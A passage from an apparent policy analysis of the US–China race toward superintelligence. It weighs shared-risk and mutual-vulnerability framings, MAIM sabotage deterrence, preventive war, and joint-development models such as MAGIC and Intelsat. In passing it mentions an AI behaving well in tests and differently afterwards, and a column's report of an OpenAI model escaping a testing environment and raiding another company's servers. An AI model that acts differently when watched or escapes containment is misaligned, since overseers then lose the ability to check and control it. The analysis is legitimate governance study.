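A supporter of racing could answer that AI able to speed up its own development could also speed up safety research. If both went ten times faster, safety would not fall behind. Much then depends on how developers divide computing power and staff between safety and capability research, and a race encourages them to favour capability. This doesn't show that fast progress must end in disaster, but it is enough to make speed a reason for caution.

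However, the shared-risk framing doesn't remove the prize. Katzke and Futerman still assume that a controlled superintelligence would bring dominance, but they argue that a racer is less likely to get to enjoy it. The framing therefore depends on how large the listener thinks the risk is.

### Readers who doubt the danger

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* shows that the shared-risk framing can do little to persuade a reader who rejects its premise. The writer regards runaway superintelligence as a science fiction trope and thinks AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The writer argues that the tools that could design a deadly virus could also design vaccines against it, and that advanced AI might help with asteroids, climate change or supply-chain collapse, so a ban could deprive people of the means to survive other disasters. The writer does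 want regulators to test and approve powerful systems, as they do for aircraft. But someone who expects AI to rescue humanity could hear a warning about extinction and still want to develop it faster.

Katzke and Futerman try to avoid this dispute by leaving the likelihood open, and they largely succeed on severity. But their argument still works only if the listener thinks the risk is worth acting on. An official who believed that developers would keep control 999 times in 1,000 could accept that failure would be catastrophic and carry on, since the risk would seem small compared with the danger of a rival's success.

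Surveys of researchers don't settle how large the risk is. Grace reported in Time that nearly half of more than 550 researchers she surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if developers built high-level machine intelligence. In the larger 2023 survey, 40% thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Many experts therefore take the danger seriously, but they don't agree that it is probable. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but a government can't use it to decide how much to give up to avoid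 that danger.

Persuading one government isn't enough, as the model by Roussel and colleagues showed. There is some sign that Beijing takes the danger seriously. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Xi Jinping spoke in 2026 of AI's "staggering speed" and of the need to prevent loss of control. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and chose quotations that show China's willingness to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample. A leader can also speak publicly about loss of control without making it a priority.

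### The careful developer's case for racing

People who believe in the danger can also conclude that they should race. If one careless developer could kill everyone, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first.

A speaker who makes loss of control sound worse strengthens the case for racing among listeners who trust their own side to be careful. The argument for racing assumes that some developers take precautions, others don't, and no agreement can hold the careless ones back. Somebody will then build superintelligence, and a careful developer that stands aside leaves the job to someone worse. If the careful developer stays ahead, it can slow down near the end and run more tests. Once it has AI it can control, it can use it to find dangerous projects elsewhere and help stop them. On this reasoning, the more dangerous a careless developer is, the stronger the careful one's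 duty to win.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose the careful developer would have a 10% chance of losing control, and the careless one a 40% chance. If the careless developer is certain to go ahead, the careful one cuts the risk by three-quarters by building first. It should still build if there is only a 50% chance that the other would, because holding back would leave a 20% risk of losing control. Holding back is safer only if the chance that the careless developer would build is below 25%.

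Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of an American lead on safety is the best-known version of this argument. A blunter version appeared in the Hindustan Times column *AI wars* in July 2026. The columnist thought that Anthropic had demonstrated the value of America's lead by holding back its Mythos model so that others could repair the security flaws it exposed. He predicted that if a self-improving AI ever established itself on the internet and terrorized computer users, it would be a Chinese one whose developer had published it for anyone to run. But he also described how one of OpenAI's models had recently escaped a supposedly secure testing environment and raided another company's servers.

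The best reply is that racing makes the careful developer less careful, which weakens its reason to race. A developer that races moves people and computing power from safety to capability. It also becomes more secretive, which limits public debate, and has fewer chances to work with its rivals on safety. If haste raised the careful developer's risk from 10% to 25% in the example, racing would be safer only if the careless one was more than 62.5% likely to go ahead. The careless developer may also be less reckless without a rival in the race. If its risk fell from 40% to 30%, that threshold would rise to 83%.

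Katzke and Futerman add that a comfortable lead may be impossible to keep. They see only a few ways for the United States to build superintelligence without a serious risk of attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but they think this is unlikely given the electricity, buildings, supply chains and researchers involved. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be very close, with no time for safety.

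Katzke and Futerman's reasoning has gaps, and a large lead may be easier to keep than they suppose. China might not recognize the stakes until later, so an American hawk could want to build quickly before it does. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless, although they think war is more likely once an intelligence explosion is clearly under way.

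A secure lead improves safety only if the leading government is willing to give up some of it to pause. When a pause would be most useful, that government would have to accept a weaker position, often without clear evidence of a problem, because the AI might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. It would also have to want to pause. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration proclaims a goal of global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, meaning that its goals would match those of its developers. Even if a careful company won the race, its government might tell it to keep going.

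Finishing first also wouldn't stop a careless rival, if left alone, from building its own superintelligence and losing control of it. To prevent that, the winner would need to get every other country to accept its safety rules, which is much more ambitious than being careful in its own laboratory. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States either to intimidate China into accepting such rules or to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses, all without provoking a war first.

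Every developer can believe that it races more carefully than the others, and a careless one will probably believe it too. A related problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises when developers honestly disagree about what is safe. If ten of them could each build a dangerous system and nine judged it too risky, the tenth would still decide the outcome for all of them. Confidence in one's own side is therefore a poor reason to race. The evidence that China is racing is also weaker than the argument for racing requires. Rendall and colleagues find that Beijing's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

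A developer that knows how to build AI more safely could share its methods. No state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share solutions. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing requires much less trust than disarmament, because the country that shares stays as strong as before. A state might hesitate if a method for controlling AI also made its rival's AI more useful. But if carelessness abroad is the main danger, racing is a poor way to reduce it, because it pushes foreign developers to hurry.

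These replies weaken the case for racing without refuting it. Someone would still have reason to try to build superintelligence first if they were almost certain that a very reckless rival would build it and that no agreement or shared safety method could affect this.

### Preferring the risk to a rival's rule

A government can also accept that the risk is large, doubt that it would be careful, and race anyway because it thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction. During the Cold War, people who thought this way said "Better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials will reason similarly about AI.

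The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that since no state can outlive humanity, a threat to humanity is a threat to every state. Katzke and Futerman agree, but doubt that this is enough to restrain a state. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts its chance of losing control at 10%. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, which it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because it sees a 10% chance of the worst outcome if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

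The decision depends heavily on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China would also run a 10% risk of losing control. Holding back then leaves a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building carries a 10% chance of extinction. On these figures, the United States should hold back if it considers Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as extinction. Many people would probably judge it less bad than that when asked as human beings, but officials whose job is to protect the state might not.

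During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton took the human view of the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Katzke and Futerman ask less of governments. They propose making the rival less likely to build. In their example, the United States should hold back once it thinks China is less than 10% likely to go ahead, even if it fears Chinese rule as much as extinction.

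An agreement with inspections could lower the figure. States often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general. With current methods, building superintelligence would require very large data centres that other states could observe from outside, and the armed forces and the economy would not yet depend on an unbuilt system. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. Inspections might therefore delay the problem without solving it permanently.

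Katzke and Futerman's doubts about democracy also bear on the choice. If victory would put a handful of Americans beyond the reach of courts and elections, winning is worth less to everyone else, though it may be worth a great deal to that handful. In Time, Grace made a similar point about companies. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot. They can use the language of an arms race to present their own interest as everyone's.

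### How public statements use the framing

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Later that year, scientists from China and the West began meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At the first meeting, in Oxford, they warned that AI might escape human control altogether and asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in 2024, they compared the task with Cold War efforts to avert nuclear conflict, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. In Venice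 the same year, they issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so nobody can win it at another's expense. In a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories added that scientists had not yet developed the knowledge needed to control such systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians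 from the left and right among the signatories, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

| | Speed | Prize | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though heads of competing companies signed |
| Venice statement, 2024 | AI may surpass human intelligence within decades, or imminently | Safety, as a good that all countries share | Chinese and Western scientists signed together |
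| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade | Health and prosperity, from AI tools that fall short of superintelligence | No country named, and the ban covers every developer |

The 2023 sentence was easy to sign because it commits signatories to so little. It doesn't say that anyone should slow down, and the comparison with nuclear war hardly implies it, since several rival states built nuclear weapons while fearing their use. The signatories' later conduct shows that the sentence is compatible with many policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, wrote the next year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and in September 2026 called on his industry to slow down.

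The 2025 statement is a better response to the argument that careful developers should win, because its prohibition applies to them too. It also separates AI tools from superintelligence, so a country could accept the ban and still expect much of the prosperity from AI. But it has no answer for an official who agrees with it and asks what happens if Beijing ignores it. The dialogues come closer to an answer, because each side can see the other's scientists sign the same warning. The signatories are scientists rather than governments, although some have access to political leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a conference in Shanghai that July about losing control through recursive self-improvement, as AI Safety in China reported in *Special Edition*. Chinese and foreign scientists signed another IDAIS statement alongside the conference.

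None of the three texts in the table mentions an intelligence explosion. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists posted in July, comes closer. Its signatories want to "disarm the next arms race", and they say that no government should permit fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it. This links speed directly to restraint, but it could still allow a developer to proceed if it is confident that it can shut its own system down.

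The dialogues have since moved to a different shared risk. At the 2026 London meeting, participants asked states to recognize a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They expected attackers with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyber capabilities of states within a year, and described loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. Washington and Beijing may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to restrain themselves, because such cooperation does not require either to give up its hope of winning. This also means that a government could agree to everything in the London statement and continue to race.

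## The mutual-vulnerability framing

Some officials will never believe that their own engineers could lose control of an AI system. The mutual-vulnerability framing gives them a different reason to hold back. Even if a government is right to want superintelligence and could control it, it may have no safe way to get it, because rivals could copy the work, sabotage it or start a war before the lead turned into dominance. An AI that always obeyed its developers would not remove this danger from other states and might make it worse, since rivals have good reason to fear a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants.

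If rivals copied the leader's work, the leader would have spent a great deal for a short advantage, and if they attacked, the leader would have provoked a war. A government that worries only about copying can still race if it guards its laboratories well, so the case for restraint depends heavily on the threat of attack.

### Why a lead might not bring dominance

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether there is a level of AI that would let its owner dominate everyone below it, as people who expect a decisive strategic advantage often imagine. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching level 30 first would then bring little advantage unless the rival was far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is an open question whether anyone could get that far ahead, particularly since armies also need large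 numbers of weapons, which AI may be slow to provide.

Followers have some advantages. Each increase in computing power and data tends to produce a smaller improvement than the last, so it can cost more to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, which it can collect as an ordinary customer.

A state could close much of the gap even faster by stealing the leader's model, if its engineers knew how to run and improve it. Security specialists rank AI developers' defences on a five-level scale, and a developer at level 5 can withstand the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. However, Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations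 in ASI Deterrence* that a country short of chips might not keep up even with the same model.

A rival that could neither copy nor steal the technology might try sabotage or a military strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that developers cannot currently prevent either, and that the rival would be strongly tempted if a competitor seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

### If AI improves itself quickly

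An intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone else could copy level 16. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, since AI could keep finding better algorithms even if extra computing power brought diminishing returns.

Their main reply is that a state dominates its rivals only if it controls its AI, and an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely. This is a good argument against racing, but it repeats the shared-risk argument, which will not convince an official who trusts the engineers.

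To persuade that official, someone would have to show that rivals would act before the gap opened, or that even a wide gap would not bring dominance. James Fearon takes the second approach in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a large arsenal would probably miss some of it, perhaps dozens of warheads. If so, no lead in AI would let one nuclear power safely dictate to another.

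But if nuclear weapons would still protect China, it has less reason to attack an American AI project. Someone can still consistently argue that dominance is too unlikely to be worth seeking but likely enough to be worth a war to prevent, because the two states have different things at stake. A 10% chance of dominance might not justify an expensive and dangerous race, yet a rival might find a 10% chance of being dominated intolerable. The rival also has to act on what it fears, which may be worse than what the leader could really do.

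### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known version of the framing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have reason to behave this way, and they want governments to make the arrangement more stable.

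Governments would first have to believe that a rival's project could threaten their survival. A state with sole control of superintelligence could hold what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" on power, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They are most concerned about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance and think it could also lead to loss of control.

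Governments would also have to detect such a project early. The very large data centres that advanced AI currently needs would make this easier, as would developers' weak security, which lets foreign intelligence services learn a good deal about their work.

The threat could begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to attacks on data centres. A leader that expected to lose its project before it paid off, and perhaps to find itself at war, would gain little from a bid for dominance. It would do better to advance at a pace its rivals could tolerate and accept inspections that showed them they had no need to attack. It would have reason to do this even if it neither trusted its rivals nor feared its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until governments had built something easier to verify.

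To estimate how likely this is to work, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps. China would have to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is 70% likely. If China did expect this, it would have to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force (60%). The United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25%.

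The same figures also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney says the logic would apply to other pairs of countries too. But even someone who expects MAIM to fail could draw a warning from them, because failure could mean that the two countries fight, not just that China does nothing and leaves the United States free to race.

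### Unclear limits and hidden progress

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile attack, which a government can usually detect. Whoever is ahead could advance in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. If AI does 50% of a company's research this spring, 70% by autumn and 90% a year later, its rivals may never find the right moment to object.

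Countries might also misjudge what they saw. A country can count an adversary's planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Developers might spread their work over many sites or hide it. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks that intelligence about rival projects would be unreliable and that there is no obvious threshold for action. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

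Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a red line. Rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AI systems that was designing the next generation without human help. They add that vague limits can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If governments misunderstood each other, mild sabotage would show the leading country that it had gone too far.

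The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because bringing down a country's grid is a dramatic act and no company does it as part of its normal business. AI companies automate more of their research all the time, with their governments' approval, and each increase resembles the last. So a vague limit might deter a sudden leap to full automation but not a gradual approach to it.

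The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. Abecassis thinks that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster. Delaney's analysis suggests that MAIM depends on a takeoff of roughly this speed. If takeoff were much faster, China might not notice in time, and if it were much slower, the United States might never get far enough ahead to be worth stopping. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than Americans that current language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might be slow to respond to signs that seemed obvious in Washington.

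In the longer run, better algorithms and chips could weaken both deterrence and inspections by making giant data centres unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but could hardly stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim otherwise. The value of MAIM therefore depends heavily on what governments and researchers would do with the extra years.

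### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection. They point out that a state that stops its programme suffers essentially the same loss as a state whose rivals sabotage its programme. Why, then, would the leader stop voluntarily?

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader, and losing the programme is worth 0, whether the leader stops it or a rival sabotages it. The leader should then try for dominance if it has any chance of success. Now suppose a failed bid would also lead to a war worth −1,000 to the leader. It should then try only if its chance of success is above about 91%. In this example, sabotage alone deters very little, and the fear of war provides nearly all the restraint.

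Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would lose more than its programme. It would have to divert money and effort from research to protect its data centres. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and rivals could then justify stronger measures. They add that sabotage could be useful even if the leader never gave up, because rivals could target the riskiest methods and push the leader towards safer ones. These losses might deter a leader that doubted it could win. But a leader that valued dominance highly would probably accept them, and the stronger measures bring back the danger of war.

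Rivals would also have to be willing to carry out their threats. Wildeford and Delaney say the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of such a strike. Governments also see AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous, so the first country to attack would look like the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression and that opinion will change as officials understand this. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, that idea became plausible only after the atomic bomb, whereas opinion about AI would have to change before any comparable event.

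### Preventive war

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. It suggests that an attack is most likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter Import AI drew the uncomfortable conclusion that explaining to officials how much AI could change the world may make war more likely, although keeping them ignorant sounds crazy too.

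The mutual-vulnerability framing suffers badly from this problem. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They worry that states will therefore neglect the danger of losing control, but note that this dismissal may also reduce the risk of preventive war. A government that does not expect a rival to become all-powerful has no reason to start such a war. For MAIM to work, governments would have to stop dismissing superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, MAIM can restrain officials only if they already believe in it, and there may always be some who have not heard of it.

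Nuclear weapons might still prevent an attack. But the United States risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody had planned to attack a data centre.

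Countries with little AI of their own are a further problem. China could hope to catch up, and it has a programme it could restrain in return for American restraint. Russia has much less to offer. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to prevent such a war.

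Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They say poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack under any policy, and MAIM at least proposes that states discuss limits, verify compliance and begin with mild measures. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, since a state that expects to be dominated will consider attacking whether or not anyone has written a strategy for it. It is less convincing as a defence of the framing, because spreading the belief that AI brings dominance would lead more states to expect to be dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

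### The comparison with nuclear war

In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the sentence in January 2022. It conveys extreme danger without suggesting that either side should hurry, and rivals who distrusted each other could both say it. An equivalent for AI might be that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, so nobody should run it.

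Reagan and Gorbachev said that a nuclear war could not be won. A supporter of MAIM could not say the same of the AI race without qualification. Hendrycks and colleagues think that there is a prize, and that a state might well win it if its rivals left it alone. On their account, the race is unwinnable only as long as other countries are able and willing to stop the leader, and an ambitious government could respond by trying to weaken that ability or willingness.

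The two kinds of deterrence also differ in more practical ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | Launching a nuclear attack | Making a bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| When rivals respond | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its project, and more if the conflict escalates |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its population | Its AI projects |

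Timing may be the most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles on submarines can safely wait after a doubtful warning of an attack, because it will still be able to retaliate if the attack is real. If a rival's superintelligence could disarm everyone, nobody could retaliate, so a government that was unsure how far its rival had got would feel pressure to act early. Under MAIM some country always needs to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side does.

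Hendrycks and Khoja reject objections that treat MAIM as retaliation. They describe it as preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They are right that MAIM can work differently from nuclear deterrence, and that rivals would not need to prove who had sabotaged a project for the threat to be effective. But if it works differently, the decades without nuclear war are weak evidence that it would be stable. Iran is not a very reassuring example either, because it had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, China and Russia all do.

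### Secrecy and hardened data centres

The framing conveys that AI could advance quickly, since rivals would be unlikely to fight over a lead they could make up later. It also gives states a reason for restraint that does not depend on goodwill. Its main weakness is that it still presents superintelligence as a way to gain dominance if rivals cannot interfere. A leader who learns this can either give up the attempt or make interference harder.

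In the second option Wildeford and Delaney describe, the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, build data centres that can withstand one, and conceal how far its work has got. They call this risky but note that it keeps a decisive American victory possible, and they don't think it is obviously more dangerous than MAIM without clear limits. Each of these measures would make China less sure of what was happening and more worried.

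Delaney shows that someone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres far from military bases and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and should keep security below the highest level, so that rivals could see what was happening. Someone who wants the United States to race could accept the same account of how vulnerable AI projects are, but should do nearly the opposite, and protect and disperse the data centres.

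It may be hard to persuade a government to remain vulnerable on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. The treaty is a precedent, and it lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew. But the two countries left their populations exposed while protecting their weapons. An AI project is both a potential weapon and a valuable part of the economy, so its owners would have commercial reasons to protect it even if they had no interest in dominance.

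Security weak enough to let in foreign spies may also let in criminals and terrorists, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about dangerous AI falling into their hands. Developers might aim for defences that could stop a criminal gang but not a major intelligence service. That target is narrow and would shift as AI made hackers more capable.

Other researchers at RAND would rather make countries less afraid of coming second. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes building up resilience, without holding back American technology. It takes the idea from the Cold War, when developments in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that expected to withstand a rival's head start would have less reason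 to race or attack. In the game model, this would lower W, the winner's advantage, for both sides. Governments could build resilience alone and wouldn't have to leave themselves open to sabotage. People who expect a fast takeoff will be harder to convince, because they may doubt that a country could prepare for a rival whose AI makes years of progress in a few months.

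## Building advanced AI jointly on the model of CERN

Building advanced AI jointly is another way to make coming second less frightening. If the leading states worked together, they would all own the result, and none would have a rival to beat. In the game model, this would lower the winner's advantage. States that shared a laboratory would also find it easier to see what the others were doing.

Supporters often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, less than ten years after a war in which several of them had been enemies. It now has more than 20 member states, which pay roughly in proportion to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. The members share the cost because none of them would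 want to pay for a machine like the Large Hadron Collider alone.

### Different projects with the same name

Some people who call for a CERN for AI want a shared laboratory for safety research. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, call this an AI Safety Project. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models to find ways to reduce the risks. The companies that own those models might not share enough of them, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be more useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is fairly hopeful about joint safety research and suggests that it might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail. Such research would leave the race in place, but whoever finished first would be more likely to know how to control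 the AI they had built.

When European politicians call for a "CERN for AI", they tend to mean a facility that would help Europe catch up. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which she described as "akin to a CERN for AI". She wanted European scientists and companies to be able to develop the largest models. This may be good industrial policy, but it adds another competitor in AI development.

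A third group wants one developer for the whole world and a ban on all others. Only this proposal could leave states with no rival to beat, and it also resembles CERN the least.

Ho and colleagues describe a less drastic option, a Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that could not build their own. More speculatively, they suggest that a neutral coalition with powerful AI could calm a race between states, because a country that fell behind its rival could turn to the coalition. But the same general-purpose system may be able to cure diseases and design weapons. Sharing it widely enough to reassure everyone might therefore spread dangerous capabilities, and the tight control needed to prevent that might not reassure anyone.

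### A single worldwide developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. A treaty would create one secure facility and forbid everyone else to develop advanced AI. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the treaty with an initial coalition of other countries, but any country could join.

The ban would apply to any training run above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would lower the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. Each member would order its cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs. The companies could do this fairly easily because they already track how much computing power their customers use. Members would check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also keep a directory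 of advanced chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

Inside the facility, scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to develop equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to more powerful systems only if they succeeded. The computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff would work in separate groups, submit to background checks and face prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with the United States and China.

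The MAGIC proposal would have many states join the ban but give few people access to the research. A country whose scientists weren't selected would still gain economically and would be safer than in an uncontrolled race. This might satisfy a small country with no prospect of building AGI. A great power would probably want to know who decides when a system is safe enough to expand, and the proposal has no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises democratic oversight, with innovation going ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe and beneficial. But American and Chinese leaders might well disagree, and it is unclear who would then prevail.

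### Intelsat as an alternative to CERN

The Oxford research group Forethought prefers a different precedent, Intelsat, in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries agreed in 1964 to set up Intelsat to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid to use the system, and in return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat for the first 15 years and hired other firms to build the satellites.

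Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. For a few of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch or a budget but couldn't block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

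Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively adapts this arrangement to AI in unusual detail. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members could train other models with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could verify that the models could not automate much AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the MAGIC proposal's and is aimed specifically at the feedback loop that could produce an intelligence explosion.

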